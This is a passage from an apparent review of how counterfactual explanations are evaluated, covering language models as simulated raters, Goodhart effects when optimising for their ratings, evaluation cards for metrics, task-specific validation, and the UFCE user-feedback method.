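Suppose that people rate one explanation 5.0 and another 4.0, and the model underrates them by 0.8 and 0.5. Its ratings are 4.2 and 3.5, which are in the right order. If people had rated the second explanation 4.8, the same errors would give 4.2 and 4.3, reversing the order.

The experiments fit this account. Across 26 comparisons, the larger the gap between people's results, the more models tended to reproduce the human order (a rank correlation of 0.54, although the comparisons overlap). Simulated users are therefore most useful for comparing very different conditions, such as a counterfactual and no explanation. Developers of counterfactual methods usually want to compare two counterfactuals, for which the gap may be small.

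### Tuning explanations to a simulated user

The equation for the model's rating has the same form as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's equation for Goodhart's law, in which a measure equals a goal plus a discrepancy. A developer who uses a simulated user to compare two finished methods does little to select for a large discrepancy. But a search that tries thousands of counterfactuals and returns the one with the highest predicted rating will favour those that the model overrates. For example, if the model overrates plans that mention saving money, the search may add a pointless change in savings to every recommendation.

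Domnich and colleagues warn that optimising explanations for a model's preferences could lead to "gaming". They also propose using their rating model to refine counterfactuals during generation, which would be a case of such optimisation. They did not test this use of the model or whether gaming occurs. Kenny and colleagues warn that relying on simulated users could favour explanations that work well for models but poorly for the people affected.

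This risk has appeared in experiments with other kinds of explanation. The punctuation code that Fernandes and colleagues describe worked on a simulated student but would have been useless to a person. In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, trained explanations helped weak language models but misled strong ones.

An experimenter could test the risk directly by varying how many valid counterfactuals a language model chooses from and having people rate its choices. If there were a Goodhart effect, the model's ratings would keep rising as the number of options grew, while people's ratings fell. A second language model could be a cheaper check, but it would miss any quirks the two models share.

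### Documenting a metric's weaknesses

Other proposals would change how researchers report and justify scores. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of explanation metrics and found that papers often fail to state which property a metric measures or when its results are valid. They propose that anyone who introduces a metric publish a card with twelve fields, including the metric's assumptions, the evidence for it, its known failures, and whether that evidence comes from a formula, laypeople or experts at work. The card must also describe how a method could score well without improving the explanation.

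Their example card covers the deletion test for feature attributions. The gaming risk listed is that an attribution could highlight features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that the model's confidence falls because of the unnatural input rather than the features' importance. Hsia and colleagues exploited a similar weakness with their wrapper. A card for proximity could include the risks that the nearest valid input is an adversarial example and that a small change in the input would take a person years to make.

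The card has no field for whether a high or low value is better, and it needs one. In the example, the area under the confidence curve is small if confidence falls quickly, so a low value should be good, yet the card describes gaming as a way to get a high score. The direction is also unclear in the studies by Liedeker and colleagues and by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, so one extra line could prevent serious misreadings.

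A card takes little work to add, since it can go in an appendix and a language model can draft the factual fields. But authors would have to think of ways to exploit their own metric, and they have little incentive to be thorough. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and having reviewers check the important fields, but they don't report a trial. The card is also meant for papers that introduce a metric, so a paper that only reports proximity or sparsity would not need one. An author could also complete the card without any evidence from people, by truthfully stating that there is none.

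### Validating a metric for one task

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the value of a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis that researchers must test on a named task before using the score in place of tests with people. For example, a bank might want to help rejected applicants choose a plan that they can complete within a year. Researchers would give applicants counterfactuals with different numbers of changes and measure how many completed their plans. If sparsity predicted completion, developers could use it for that task, but they could not assume it would work for another, such as helping a defendant contest a bail decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such tests to measure performance, not whether people find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

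Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 35% used quantitative metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has proved them relevant to real work. The survey doesn't establish that this is the reason, and more respondents used metrics than ran user studies (12%).

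Validation on a task would catch errors that a card could miss. In the internship experiments, it would have shown that the nearest résumé often led to a slower plan, even if nobody had thought to list time as a missing factor. It is also much more expensive. Following applicants for a year would cost far more than collecting ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues' samples were small even with about 2,000 sets of ratings.

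A measure validated once may not stay valid. If researchers validate sparsity on ordinary counterfactuals and developers then optimise much harder for it, the new counterfactuals may fall outside the range the experiment covered, and researchers would need to repeat the test on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual research for its precise objective, the smallest change that alters the output. That precision makes claims easier to test, but it also makes the objective easy to optimise before anyone has tested its value to users.

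### Asking people for their limits

Developers can also ask each applicant what she can change instead of predicting it. *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) presents an algorithm that lets a person choose which features may change and set a range for each. For example, the applicant could allow her income to rise by up to $5,000 and refuse any change to the loan amount.

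UFCE finds approved applicants similar to her and narrows her ranges to values that occur among them. It then tries changing one, two or three features at a time. For a single numerical feature, it tests the middle of the range. If that value works, it looks for a smaller change; otherwise it tries a larger one. For groups of features, it starts with those that carry the most information about one another, and predicts suitable values for the second and third from the rest of the record. It rejects candidates that don't flip the decision or that look like outliers.

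This removes some of the worst errors in a distance score, because the search cannot recommend a degree to someone who has ruled it out. But UFCE still looks for the smallest change within the permitted ranges, so it can misjudge which of two acceptable changes is easier. It also depends on the person stating the right limits, and a student who didn't know the course timetable could not have stated a limit based on it. Suffian and colleagues suggest that credit managers could set the ranges from experience, but that would again mean guessing the applicant's limits.

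The 2024 evaluation used simulated user feedback and no human participants. On five datasets, UFCE did better than DiCE and another method on proximity, sparsity and feasibility. A counterfactual counts as feasible here if it is valid, plausible and sufficiently focused on the features the user selected. UFCE is built around those selections, so it should achieve this easily. The later game study by Suffian and colleagues provides better evidence because real players used the methods. Players given UFCE relied on its suggestions significantly more than those given DiCE, although greater reliance helps people only when the advice is good.

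### The case for automated metrics

A strong argument for automated metrics is that they take less time and money than user studies. The 206 people who rated the 30 scenarios for Domnich and colleagues took an average of 42 minutes each, or about 144 hours in total. Brughmans and colleagues scored 160,000 counterfactuals by computer. A developer who changes one line of code can repeat such a test the same day, but few could afford to recruit another 206 people. Other researchers can also repeat the test exactly. *RecourseBench* supports this by giving competing methods the same datasets and the same rules about which features may change.

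Automated checks can also find faults that raters cannot see, such as a recommendation that does not flip the model's output. A developer who optimised only for people's ratings could end up with persuasive advice that doesn't work.

Defenders can also point out that user studies are small and their results conflict. For example, the alien game's results support small changes, but the image-correction study's results do not. Domnich and colleagues add that experts are hard to recruit and that different groups disagree about what makes a good explanation. A developer would therefore have trouble finding a single human standard to replace proximity.

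Part of this disagreement is informative, however, because the studies asked people to do different things. A counterfactual that helps someone improve by trial and error need not be the best reason for a rejection. A formula that gives the same answer for every purpose hides these differences. A large sample doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces random error but not bias in the formula. If proximity understates how hard it is to get a degree, it will do so across all 160,000 counterfactuals. *RecourseBench* accepts that no single metric is sufficient, but still describes average distance as capturing "the overarching cost of the recommended changes". The defence is therefore much stronger for using automated checks to reject broken counterfactuals than for using proximity to rank the ones that work.
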